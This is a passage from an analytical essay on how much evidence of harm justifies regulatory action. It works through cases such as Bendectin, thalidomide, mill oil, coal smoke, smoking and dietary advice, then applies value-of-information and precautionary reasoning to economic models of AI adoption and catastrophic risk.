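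According to *Maternal safety of the delayed-release doxylamine and pyridoxine combination*, the FDA twice found that the company had not withdrawn Bendectin for reasons of safety or effectiveness, and in April 2013 it approved the same two ingredients under the name Diclegis. By then, American women had gone thirty years without an approved drug for nausea in pregnancy.

It is uncertain how well the drug works, so the evidence so far may not refute Hill's claim that no great harm would follow. *Doxylamine-pyridoxine for nausea and vomiting of pregnancy randomized placebo controlled trial* (Persaud, Meaney and colleagues, 2018) reanalysed the trial that led to the new approval. That trial randomly assigned 280 women to the drug or a placebo and scored their symptoms on a 13-point scale. The drug improved scores by 0.73 points more than the placebo under one method of handling missing data,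 and by 0.38 points, which could be chance, under another. The trial's plan had treated 3 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. On these figures, women without the drug lost very little. But the trial enrolled women with moderate symptoms, and nobody in either group developed the severe form, so it provides little evidence on whether the drug keeps women out of hospital.

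The drug may also have caused a kind of harm nobody was looking for. Murphy, Cirillo and colleagues (2023), in *In utero exposure to antiemetic and risk of adult-onset colorectal cancer*, followed 18,751 people born in California between 1959 and 1967. By age 50, about 0.94% of those whose mothers had received Bendectin had developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.26% of the others. If the drug caused the difference, it produced nearly 7 extra cancers per 1,000 children, almost seventy times the rate of harm in Page's example. Murphy and colleagues suspect the dicyclomine, which could have been left out without making the drug less effective against nausea.

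This is one observational study with only 12 cancers in the exposed group, so treating its finding as established would be rash. Still, forty years after the withdrawal, people can disagree about both F and M for one of the most studied drugs in pregnancy, although Hill dealt with F in two short sentences.

### Thalidomide

With thalidomide, the damage came from acting too late. A German company, Chemie Grünenthal, introduced the drug in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) reports that companies sold it in 46 countries, advertised it as completely safe and gave doctors free samples for their patients. The drug severely damaged more than 10,000 children. Many had hands attached almost directly to their shoulders, and others had damaged eyes, ears or hearts.

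The first warning signs were cases of nerve damage in adults who had taken thalidomide. Reports of deformed babies followed, but doctors didn't connect them with the drug at first. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently identified it as the cause, and the German and British companies withdrew it that November. Medical Xpress (2018), drawing on a history of the disaster, reports that the drug remained on sale in Canada for another three months. The Canadian health minister later denied that his government had delayed.

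There may have been earlier chances to stop. The same article says that an American company tested the drug in 1958 and declined to sell it, partly because two women in its tests had deformed babies. It also says that a doctor at Grünenthal heard of more such babies in 1959. Vargesson notes that people still dispute what testing Grünenthal did and when it learned of the danger.

The evidence about thalidomide was much easier to interpret than the evidence about Bendectin. Lenz and Knapp (1962), in *Die Thalidomid-Embryopathie*, reported that the new pattern of deformities affected 0.17% of newborns in Hamburg, or about 1 in 600, while other malformations had not increased. Since these deformities had previously been very rare, a modest number of cases among women who had taken one drug gave a high likelihood ratio. Bendectin's accusers blamed it for many unrelated and already familiar defects,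 so their case reports gave a ratio close to 1. Counting the worrying letters in the journals would not have revealed this difference.

The United States largely escaped because a regulator acted on weak evidence. The Conversation recounts that in September 1960 the FDA received the application to sell thalidomide and gave it to Frances Kelsey, a new employee. She kept asking the company for more data. She worried about the nerve damage and about what the drug might do in pregnancy, although nobody had yet shown that it harmed a fetus. Her decision fits Hill's reasoning well, because if she had been wrong, Americans would have waited longer for another sedative when they already had others.

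It fits her decision better than it fits the Bendectin case because refusing a new sedative is a different action from removing the only approved treatment for an illness, even when the evidence of harm is the same. Hill's phrase "restrict the use of a drug" covers both actions, and asking whether the company and the patient will "survive" doesn't distinguish between them either.

### Mill oil and household coal

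Hill's industrial example seems to allude to the Lancashire cotton mills, where he had done some of his early research. Spinners who worked at machines called mules leaned over rows of oiled spindles, and the oil soaked through their clothes. By the early 1920s, surgeons in Manchester had noticed how many of their patients with scrotal cancer were mule-spinners. The connection was plausible because the same cancer was notoriously common among chimney sweeps. Hill quotes Doll's estimate that, even in the 1910s, sweeps died of it at about 200 times the rate of workers with no special exposure to tar or mineral oils.

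Mills could have switched to more highly refined oils, or to the animal and vegetable oils that spinners had used before cheap mineral oil replaced them in the nineteenth century. Yet Britain did not require safer oils on mule spindles until 1953, in regulations that also provided for medical examinations. By then the evidence was about thirty years old, and mule-spinning was in decline. Hill was probably right that a mistaken change would have caused little injustice. But that didn't make anyone act quickly, partly because mill owners would have had to pay for the more expensive oil, while the risk of cancer fell on spinners, who had to accept it as part of the job.

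Hill also took for granted that the new oil would be "non-carcinogenic". Mineral oil had itself been a replacement, and nobody seems to have expected it to cause cancer. If a substitute is hazardous, the expected harm from it counts against acting.

Hill reported that a nickel refinery in South Wales changed its process in 1923, long before anyone had recognised a special hazard there. The change removed the danger for men who started work afterwards. None of them had developed cancer of the nose, and their rate of lung cancer was no higher than normal. The men who had started earlier went on dying. Between 1948 and 1956, 48 people from the refinery died of lung cancer, compared with about 10 expected at normal rates. In a slow disease like this, deaths continue for decades after a late decision, which is easy to overlook when estimating M.

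His remark about making people burn a fuel they dislike is odder, because Britain had begun doing so nine years earlier. In December 1952, cold, still weather trapped coal smoke over London for five days. Deaths rose almost at once, and early estimates put the excess at about 4,000. Later researchers have argued that it was as high as 12,000, because deaths stayed high for months and officials had blamed influenza for many of them. The Clean Air Act 1956 allowed local councils to create smoke control areas, where households had to replace ordinary coal on open fires with coke, gas, electricity or another smokeless fuel.

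The evidence against the pollution was strong, because deaths had risen with it and an ordinary winter could not explain the increase. But nobody could say how much of the harm came from the smoke and how much from the sulphur dioxide that came with it. The Act dealt mainly with smoke. Parliament therefore acted without knowing the whole mechanism, much as Hill thought factory doctors should act.

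Councils normally repaid householders seven-tenths of the cost of adapting their fireplaces, with help from the central government. Families paid the rest and bought the new fuel, which often cost more. Such a grant doesn't reduce F, because it only shifts the cost from the household to taxpayers. It does make a false alarm less unjust, since a family no longer pays most of the cost of a public mistake. Councils could also proceed one district at a time.

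Hill treated the loss of a coal fire as a serious burden, and in 1956 many people would have agreed. But within a generation most British homes had changed to gas or electric heating, largely because it was cleaner and more convenient. Some of what looked like a permanent sacrifice was therefore temporary, since most people would soon have given up coal anyway. Hill may have overestimated this burden, even if he took the woman's nausea too lightly.

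### The smoking puzzle

Hill set a high standard of evidence for acting on cigarettes, but the death rates in his address seem to support a lower one, since a large loss of life ought to lower the threshold for action. Among British doctors, lung cancer killed 0.07 per 1,000 non-smokers a year. The rate was 0.57 among those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. The heaviest smokers therefore ran an extra risk of about 2.2 in 1,000 every year, which would add up to roughly 1 in 15 over thirty years.

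Hill cited 36 inquiries that had found an association between smoking and lung cancer, and he had spent years defending the conclusion that smoking was the cause, so he did not think the evidence was lacking. It is unclear why he thought compulsion needed such strong evidence.

A ban would affect millions of people, but that doesn't explain much by itself. Doubling the number of smokers doubles both the pleasure lost if the alarm is false and the deaths if it is true, so the ratio of F to M stays the same. The number of smokers matters only if it brings additional harms, such as widespread smuggling or contempt for the law.

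A better answer is that people value smoking and deciding for themselves. The 90% threshold assumed earlier for Hill's third grade is less implausible when read as the loss from acting divided by the loss averted. For heavy smokers, whose extra risk of death is 2.2 in 1,000 a year, it means that a year of smoking is worth 90% of that risk, or about one life for every 500 smokers. That is a very high value to put on smoking, but not an unimaginable one. Some people knew the risk and smoked anyway, although addiction makes it hard to tell how much they wanted to.

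This calculation includes only lung cancer, but Hill also thought there was good evidence that smoking caused some deaths from coronary thrombosis. Including those deaths increases the harm that action would prevent, so the pleasure of smoking would have to be worth even more to keep the threshold at 90%. Defending such a high standard requires counting forcing people to quit as a harm in itself, apart from the lost pleasure.

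Distinguishing between informing people and compelling them removes most of the difficulty. A ban applies one threshold of evidence to everybody, whereas a warning gives smokers the probability and lets them apply their own. Someone who barely enjoys cigarettes can stop on a 10% suspicion, while someone who loves them can wait for near certainty or carry on regardless. If the warning is wrong, the smokers who would lose most by quitting are the least likely to have quit. A mistaken warning therefore does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so weaker evidence is enough to justify a warning. Governments have relied mostly on warnings, taxes and limits on where people may smoke.

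This reasoning works less well for Hill's other examples. A mule-spinner who knew about the oil could protect himself only by leaving his job. A Londoner could give up her own coal fire and still breathe the smoke from her neighbours'. Respect for personal choice is a reason to demand strong evidence before stopping someone from harming himself, but a much weaker reason when his choice harms others. Hill put coal and cigarettes in the same grade because people like both, and he did not mention who was at risk.

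A false warning can also do serious damage when people feel that they have no safe choice left. American women began to abandon Bendectin although nobody had banned it, and the rise in hospital admissions began while it was still on sale. Slaughter and colleagues also mention anecdotal reports that some women had abortions, fearing they had already harmed the fetus.

### Advice about fat

Governments never made people give up fats and sugar, which was Hill's last example. They gave advice instead. In 1977 a US Senate committee published dietary goals that advised Americans to eat less fat, especially saturated fat, and in 1983 British experts issued similar advice. Both hoped to reduce heart disease.

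In 2015 Zoë Harcombe and colleagues reviewed the randomised trials that had been available by then. They found six, with 2,467 men in total. In the groups that changed their diet 370 men had died, and in the comparison groups 370 had died too. The researchers concluded that the trials had not supported the advice. Critics answered that the trials were too small to detect a modest benefit, that most of the men already had heart disease, and that the advice had also drawn on comparisons between populations and on evidence that saturated fat raises cholesterol.

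Both sides have a point, because six small trials that found no difference in deaths are no evidence of a benefit but only weak evidence against a modest one. A later review by Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical research, found that cutting saturated fat for at least two years reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a sixth, but had little or no effect on deaths. Whether that shows that the original advice was right depends partly on whether the advice is taken to mean saturated fat or fat in general.

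The official advice also changed school meals, food labels and what manufacturers put in their products, so it affected people who had never decided to follow it. Any harm it did also depended on what they ate instead, since replacing butter with vegetable oil doesn't have the same effect as replacing it with sugar. Phillips and Goodman complained that experts make dietary recommendations without considering how large the benefit is, let alone what people lose by avoiding their favourite foods.

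### When the cost of acting is uncertain

An official who doesn't know F can use its average value in the formula, weighting each possible value by how likely she thinks it is. In Page's example, relief worth $30 a woman gave a threshold of 30%, and the threshold rises or falls in proportion to the relief. It would be 3% if the drug barely works and the relief is worth $3, and 60% if the drug also keeps women out of hospital and the relief is worth $60.

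Suppose the official thinks costs of $3 and $60 are equally likely. The average is $31.50, so the threshold is 31.5%. Being unsure about the cost is therefore not in itself a reason to demand more or less evidence of harm, provided that the cost of acting doesn't depend on whether the hazard is real. An estimate that is consistently too low or too high does distort the threshold. Hill may have estimated the cost too low for the morning-sickness drug and too high for the coal fire.

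If she estimates the probability of harm at 20%, she should withdraw the drug when the relief is worth $3 and keep it on sale when it is worth $60. Another study of birth defects might leave her estimate near 20%, but a good trial of how well the drug works could settle the decision without adding any evidence about whether it is dangerous.

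## When waiting for more evidence is worth its cost

Besides acting or leaving things as they are, the official can usually wait for better evidence and decide then. If the hazard is real, it goes on doing damage while she waits, so waiting makes sense only if what she learns is likely to improve her decision enough to outweigh the harm from the delay.

### A worked example

Suppose acting against a hazard costs 10 and averts a loss of 100 if the hazard is real. The official thinks there is a 20% chance that it is. Acting now averts an expected loss of 0.2 × 100 = 20, so after subtracting the cost of 10, it is worth 10 more than doing nothing. Her 20% is above the evidence threshold p*, which is 10/100, or 10%.

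Now suppose researchers offer her a free study that takes a year and is never wrong. During that year a share d of the loss becomes unavoidable, perhaps because more workers have breathed in the dust. If the study shows that the hazard is real, she will pay 10 and avert what is left of the loss, 100 × (1 − d), for a net gain of 90 − 100d. If it shows that the hazard is not real, she will do nothing and pay nothing. There is a 20% chance of the first result, so

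value of waiting = 0.2 × (90 − 100d) = 18 − 20d

Waiting is better than acting now if 18 − 20d is more than 10, or d is below 0.4. If more than 40% of the loss would become unavoidable during the year, she should act without the study.

If the study took no time, waiting would be worth 18, which is 8 more than acting now. This 8 is the value of information, the expected gain from learning more before choosing. It comes entirely from avoiding a false alarm, since there is an 80% chance that the hazard isn't real, in which case the study would save her the 10. She has to weigh this gain against the loss from the delay, which is 20d.

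The more likely she thinks the hazard is, the less delay she should tolerate. At a probability of 50%, acting now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 45 − 50d, so she should wait only if d is below 0.1. At 5%, which is below the threshold, she wouldn't act without the study. Waiting is then worth 4.5 − 5d, which is positive unless at least 90% of the loss becomes unavoidable. Two people can therefore both call for more research, though only the one who would otherwise act now gives anything up by waiting.

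### A study that misses half of real hazards

Few studies are perfect. Suppose this one never raises a false alarm but misses half of real hazards. Given the 20% chance that the hazard is real, the study has a 10% chance of finding it and a 90% chance of finding nothing. If it finds nothing, the probability that the hazard is real is still 0.1/0.9, or about 11%.

This is still above the 10% threshold, so if the study took no time, the official should act whatever it found, and waiting would be worth the same 10 as acting now. The study would teach her something, but it has no value to her because no result would change her decision.

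Any delay makes waiting for this study worse than acting now. If d is below 0.1, she should act whatever the study finds, and waiting is worth 10 − 20d. If d is larger, she should act only if the study finds the hazard, because otherwise the probability of a hazard is 11% and too little of the loss can still be prevented to justify acting. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × (90 − 100d), or 9 − 10d. Both amounts are less than the 10 she gets by acting now.

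A study with the opposite fault, one that detects every real hazard but also wrongly flags a quarter of harmless things, would be much more useful. The official would pay 10 unnecessarily in a quarter of the 80% of cases with no hazard, an expected cost of 2. Waiting would be worth 16 − 20d, only slightly less than with the perfect study. When a missed hazard costs much more than a false alarm, a study has to be good at finding real hazards to be worth waiting for, but it can raise some false alarms.

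Hill's readers noticed how often people wait for research that couldn't change what they should do. Phillips and Goodman complained that pursuing statistical significance leads society to postpone useful policies while researchers try to show what everyone already believes.

### Acting too early and acting too late

In the example, the official could never get her 10 back. Suppose instead that she acts now while the study goes ahead, and can recover 5 if it shows there was no hazard. There is an 80% chance of that, so acting now is worth 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 14. Waiting is better only if d is below 0.2. If she could recover the whole 10, acting now would be worth 18 and she would have no reason to wait.

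This gives a rule with the same form as the evidence threshold. Acting too early wastes whatever part of the cost she can't recover, and acting too late loses whatever part of the harm has become unavoidable. As long as late action would still be worthwhile, she should act now rather than wait for a perfect study if the probability of the hazard is above

unrecoverable cost / (unrecoverable cost + loss that delay makes unavoidable)

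If the unrecoverable cost is 10 and 40% of the loss becomes unavoidable, this is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, the same as the earlier result.

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, considered irreversible projects. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument using a piece of land that people can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, but if people preserve it, they can choose again once they know more.

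Suppose, with invented numbers, that a valley would be worth 50 in the second period if dammed, and either 20 or 100, with equal probability, if left wild. The wild valley is worth 60 on average, so an analyst who works only with averages would build the dam now if it earned more than 10 in the first period. But if people wait, they will learn the wild valley's value and can build the dam if it is 20 or leave the valley alone if it is 100. Waiting therefore gives them an average of 75, so they should build now only if the dam would earn more than 25 in the first period.

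The difference between 75 and 60 is what Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Fisher shows that it is never negative and that it doesn't depend on people disliking risk. He also admits that generations of economists, including himself, had used the averages.

Waiting can be wrong even when the quasi-option value is positive. If the dam would earn 20 in the first period, building it now is worth 70 and waiting is worth 75. Learning is worth 15, but waiting is better by only 5 because people give up the first period's earnings. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if people preserve the valley from the net value of preserving it. In the official's example, these are 8 and 8 − 20d. Someone who argues for delay by pointing out how much we would learn has given only the value of learning.

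This reasoning seems to favour precaution, because people can build a dam later but cannot recover a lost valley. Gollier and Treich (2003) use it in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* to ask when economics justifies the precautionary principle, and they link precaution to irreversible harm and the prospect of better information. On this view, expecting science to improve can be a reason to take more care now, because care keeps choices open until that information arrives.

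But the effect doesn't hold in every case. People who expect to know more soon may reasonably take more risk today, trusting that they can adjust later. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Protective measures can also be hard to undo. The OECD points out in its guidance on quasi-option value that policy costs may be irreversible, for example when firms have to buy equipment that has only one use. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* compares a new rule to a factory that a firm can't sell once built, because governments rarely repeal rules. If that is right, regulators should be slower to act than a simple comparison of costs and benefits suggests.

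Irreversibility can therefore support either side, because neither the money a factory spends on new equipment nor the health of a worker who develops cancer can be recovered. To decide between them, we have to estimate how likely each loss is and how much of it is permanent, as in the rule above. The online essay *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that reversibility is a matter of degree and that people are sometimes surprised by what turns out to be reversible. The effects of a temporary licensing rule are easier to undo than those of a rule that leads an industry to rebuild its factories, even if both rules would be equally hard to repeal.

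### Economic models of AI adoption

Economists have used similar reasoning to ask how quickly society should adopt AI. In their models, waiting usually means delaying the technology, whereas in arguments about regulation it usually means delaying the rules while the technology goes ahead. A model that favours delaying the technology may therefore be an argument against delaying the rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy where each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster that damages the industries using it, and some of them can't switch back. The longer people go without a disaster, the more confident they become that there won't be one. The best policy is then to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the least dangerous industries and usually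 speeding up later.

In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half the industries using the new technology can't switch back. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, every industry adopts the new one in about 40 years. If the new one instead improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

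In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, faster improvement in a technology surprisingly leads to slower adoption. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement would make a disaster worse. It also puts more of the benefits in the future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them. When they assume instead that the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster improvement leads to faster adoption.

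The long delays also depend on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so early adopters gain almost nothing from it. They depend, too, on people learning slowly, with 20 years without a disaster lowering its probability only from 20% to about 8%, and learning at the same rate no matter how few industries use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or might increase the risk, and that nobody has good estimates of the figures.

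Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) shows how much depends on that last assumption. In his main model, people discover harm only by using AI, and the more widely they use it, the more likely they are to notice it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI system brings benefits of 10 a year but has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 30 a year. The expected damage is 10.5 a year, so a regulator with no chance to learn more would reject the system. But suppose a full year of use would reveal any harm, and the regulator could then withdraw the system. The first year brings an expected loss of 0.5, and the second brings a 65% chance of gaining 10, which is an expected gain of 6.5. The expected gain over both years is 6, so the regulator should allow the trial.

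If nobody can withdraw the system, adopting it fully loses 0.5 on average in each of the two years, for a total loss of 1. A partial rollout can still be worthwhile. Releasing the system to half the possible users loses 0.25 on average in the first year. There is a 17.5% chance that harm comes to light, in which case those users are stuck with a harmful system, for a further loss of 10. If no harm appears, the regulator can extend the system to everyone. Over the two years, the half-scale rollout gains 1 on average.

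Gans compares this kind of learning with learning in a laboratory, which doesn't require public use. The table shows how each kind changes the best initial rate of adoption, compared with when no learning is possible.

| How people discover harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile, possibly faster if it did not |
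| In a laboratory | No change | Slower if AI already looked worthwhile, otherwise no change |

Neither kind of learning works for every danger. Gans notes that laboratory tests may miss effects that depend on how people behave. A new social media algorithm, for example, might look harmless in the short term but have broader effects on behaviour once in use. Learning from use works only if the first signs of harm are small enough to survive and correct. Gans mostly has in mind harms like misinformation and lost jobs, and his results don't carry over to a danger whose first sign is a catastrophe.

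Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) combine both kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology that it can't later scale back. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator but is more willing to take risks, because it gains more than society does if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. They conclude that the regulator should cap the technology's scale at each date and decide how far to raise the cap as evidence comes in.

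The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. If the firm goes up to the cap, it reaches the scale the regulator would have chosen. If the firm stops short, it probably knows something worrying, and because it is less cautious than society, society would want it to stop too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy does better in the worst case when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or exactly what it wants. Their proof assumes that the regulator can measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap, but they leave open how.

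In a 2023 open letter, prominent people called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that this seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and scaling them up had taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling give their view some support. The absence of harm is weaker evidence, since on Acemoglu and Lensman's figures, three years without a disaster would lower the probability of one only from 20% to about 18%.

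### Where the evidence comes from

All these results depend on how the evidence arrives. Some evidence arrives without any action by the official, for example when researchers elsewhere are already running a trial. In that case, she has to consider only the delay.

Somebody often has to pay for the evidence. If the perfect study cost 3, waiting for it would be worth 15 − 20d, and she should wait only if d were below 0.25. If nobody commissions the study, she will know no more next year than she does now, and acting then will be worth 10 − 20d, instead of the 10 that acting now is worth. Calling for more evidence without arranging for anyone to produce it therefore only delays action. This is one reason some people favour rules that make AI developers test their models and report the results.

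The people best placed to produce the evidence may have reasons not to. Uncertainty benefits a company that is already selling a suspected product and hurts one that is waiting for permission to sell. Frances Kelsey could keep asking for more data on thalidomide because Americans could not buy the drug while she waited, and the company had to answer her questions to sell it. In Germany, where thalidomide was already on sale, every month of waiting exposed more women to it.

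Sometimes the only evidence of a hazard is the harm it does. If the harm comes as a single disaster, the whole loss has happened by the time there is proof, so d is 1 and waiting for proof amounts to deciding not to act. If the harm begins with a few minor accidents, d may be small and waiting may be sensible. But d is the share of the loss that has become unavoidable, which can be much larger than the share anyone has seen, as with the slow-developing cancers among the Welsh nickel workers. AI policy sometimes uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late.

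### When "wait and see" is reasonable

Waiting is the better choice only if the test is good at finding real hazards, the delay is short, and the official can act afterwards. Any of these conditions can fail even if the others hold.

The third is the easiest to overlook. By the time the results arrive, companies and their customers may depend on the product, or the government may have lost interest. In the worked example, a hazard that the study finds but nobody acts on does the same damage as one the study misses. The value of waiting therefore depends on the chance that, if the hazard is real, the study will find it *and* the government will act. The table shows how high that chance must be for waiting to do as well as acting now, using the costs and the 20% probability from the worked example and assuming no false alarms.

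| Share of the loss that becomes unavoidable | Value of waiting for a perfect study, if action is certain to follow | Chance of finding and acting on a real hazard needed to match acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 56% |
| 10% | 16 | 63% |
| 20% | 14 | 71% |
| 30% | 12 | 83% |
| 40% | 10 | 100% |

Suppose a study would catch 80% of real hazards, and there is a 70% chance that the government would still act on a bad result. The chance that a real hazard would be both caught and acted on is then 56%, so waiting is about as good as acting now if the study takes no time, and worse if any noticeable part of the loss becomes unavoidable in the meantime. Someone who wants to wait could improve these odds by getting the government to commit in advance to acting on a bad result. If action were certain, the same study would be worth waiting for if less than about 27% of the loss became unavoidable.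 For AI, the 80% is also in doubt, because tests of AI models can miss real dangers.

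## Catastrophic losses with small or uncertain probabilities

When M is the loss of most of humanity, the evidence threshold p* is extremely low. If a measure costs 1 unit and would avert the whole loss, p* is 1 in 1,000 for a loss of 1,000 units and 1 in a billion for a loss of a billion units. It seems anyone could justify a measure by describing a worse disaster, without adding any evidence that it will happen.

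Some arguments for preventing catastrophes come close to this. Longtermists, who think the interests of future generations should weigh heavily in today's decisions, often include in M all the people who would never be born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that one prominent argument of this kind "overshoots", because it implies that humanity should reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices. They think democratic governments can't act on such a principle, and that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

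### Pascal's mugging

The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the underlying problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his story, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill an enormous number of people if refused. The victim is almost certain this is a lie, but suppose he gives it a one-in-a-trillion chance of being true and values each life at $10 million, roughly as American regulators do. A threat to kill a million people then has an expected cost of $10, so he should hand over the five dollars. If he lowers the probability, the mugger can make up for it by threatening more people.

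Philosophers have proposed several solutions, all of which have drawbacks. One is to cap how bad an outcome can be, so that the mugger can't keep raising the stakes. If the cap is the death of everyone now alive, then at $10 million a life it is about $80 quadrillion. A $100 billion measure that was certain to save everyone would still be worth taking if the probability of the catastrophe were above about 1 in 800,000. A much lower cap would mean treating eight billion deaths as hardly worse than one billion.

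People could instead ignore any probability below a cut-off. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000. This was roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day, a risk such men disregarded. But small risks add up. If each of 10,000 factories has a 1 in 20,000 chance of exploding this year, every owner could ignore the danger under Buffon's cut-off, yet there is about a 40% chance of at least one explosion.

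The economist Robin Hanson suggested that a story should become less believable as more lives supposedly depend on one person's choice, because few people can ever be in that position. This stops the mugger from winning just by naming a bigger number. But anyone whose choice really did determine whether millions of people lived would also need extraordinary evidence before believing it.

Some philosophers accept that the victim should pay, or at least that the alternatives are worse. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every theory has at least one of three unattractive results: tiny chances of enormous gains can outweigh anything, people may turn down any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk, or people have inconsistent preferences, preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

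An official can make some progress without settling this question. A liar is about as likely to make this threat as an honest wizard, so the threat has a likelihood ratio of about 1. It gives her no more reason to believe the mugger than to believe some other being will kill a million people if she pays. She can't prove that the two possibilities cancel out exactly, but she has no evidence about which is more likely.

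Most published estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are far above one in a trillion, so the problem doesn't arise for AI risk as a whole, but it can arise for a single measure. If the risk is 3% and a reporting rule would reduce it by a thousandth of its size, the rule removes about a 1 in 33,000 chance of disaster. Buffon would have ignored a chance that small, although many such rules together could matter.

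### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is meant for threats like these, but its versions differ greatly. Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, a lack of "full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. This version is weak because it rules out one excuse for delay without requiring any particular action.

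It is close to Hill's remarks on incomplete science. It also mentions cost ("cost-effective"), but it doesn't indicate how strong the evidence must be, whereas Hill's three grades give some guidance. His grades also cover lesser harms, since he thought a factory could change its oil to avoid a reversible hazard.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something new. The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature states that activities should not proceed when people don't fully understand their potential harms. In the 1998 Wingspread Statement, a group of scientists and activists argued that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof.

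Hill would have agreed with a strong version of the precautionary principle about restricting a drug for morning sickness, but only because he expected a mistaken restriction to do little harm, which is not a factor in the strong version. He would have completely rejected the strong version for cigarettes and household fuel, since it would make people do without them until there was very strong evidence that they were safe.

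A numerical example illustrates Phillips and Goodman's complaint that this "merely reverses the default." Suppose "proof" means 95% certainty. A regulator who requires proof of harm will act only when the probability of harm is above 95%, and one who requires proof of safety will act when it is above 5%. Neither adjusts the threshold to how bad each kind of mistake would be. By the formula, a 5% threshold is right only when a missed hazard is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is 1,000 times as bad, even requiring proof of safety is not cautious enough.

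The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a more damaging criticism in *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he argued that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. Nuclear power might cause a disaster, so the principle forbids it. But banning nuclear power might mean burning more coal, which also threatens health and the climate, so the principle forbids the ban too. Sunstein thought people found the principle helpful only because they noticed some of the risks and overlooked the rest.

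A strong precautionary principle likewise forbids releasing a powerful AI model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but also forbids blocking the release, since the model might have helped researchers stop a pandemic.

### Three repairs

Sunstein proposed a narrower precautionary principle, limited to catastrophic harm. It lets regulators take special measures against a risk whose worst case is catastrophic, even if they can't reliably judge how probable it is. They still have to consider what the measures would cost and whether the measures might cause a different catastrophe. This deals with the factory owner who worries about every new chemical, but it helps less when regulating and not regulating could each lead to catastrophe.

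Stephen Gardiner's *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) uses a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People who always followed this rule would never cross a road. Gardiner therefore followed the philosopher John Rawls in limiting it to cases where people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and could face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. He added that the outcomes must be realistic, which excludes the threat made by Pascal's mugger.

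AI meets some of these conditions better than others. Few people would call extinction acceptable, and the probabilities are unreliable. But many people care a great deal about the benefits AI could bring, such as cures for diseases, so a permanent ban doesn't fit Gardiner's rule well. A short delay fits better, because people would lose less by waiting for these benefits than by giving them up.

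Daniel Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) starts from Sunstein's objection. Steel requires a precaution to be consistent, meaning that the version of the principle used to justify it must not also count against it. Someone who would ban AI research because it has one scientifically plausible route to disaster would have to drop the ban if the ban had an equally plausible route to disaster. She could then look for another measure, or require stronger evidence and see whether only one of the two disasters still qualifies. Among the consistent precautions, Steel would choose the least costly.

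These repairs make precaution usable, but they rely on words such as "realistic" and "plausible" to exclude far-fetched scenarios. Whoever applies those words still has to decide which scenarios are too far-fetched, which amounts to setting a minimum probability without stating it. The official may find her decision easier to defend if she says roughly what that probability is.

### When the measure has risks of its own

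Decision theory can include the risks that Sunstein accused people of overlooking. Suppose a measure costs 1 and halves the chance of a loss of 1,000. If the loss would be certain without it, the measure averts 500 on average, so p* is 1/500, or 0.2%.

Now suppose the measure itself adds a 0.1% chance of an equal loss. That is an expected loss of 1, which raises the measure's total cost to 2 and doubles the threshold p* to 0.4%. In general, p* rises by two percentage points for every percentage point of risk the measure adds.

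| Chance of an equal loss added by the measure | Threshold p* |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 10.2% |

An official who thinks the original danger has a 1% probability should therefore adopt the measure if it adds less than a 0.4% chance of disaster, and reject it if it adds more. If she has no idea how much risk it adds, she can't tell whether to adopt it.

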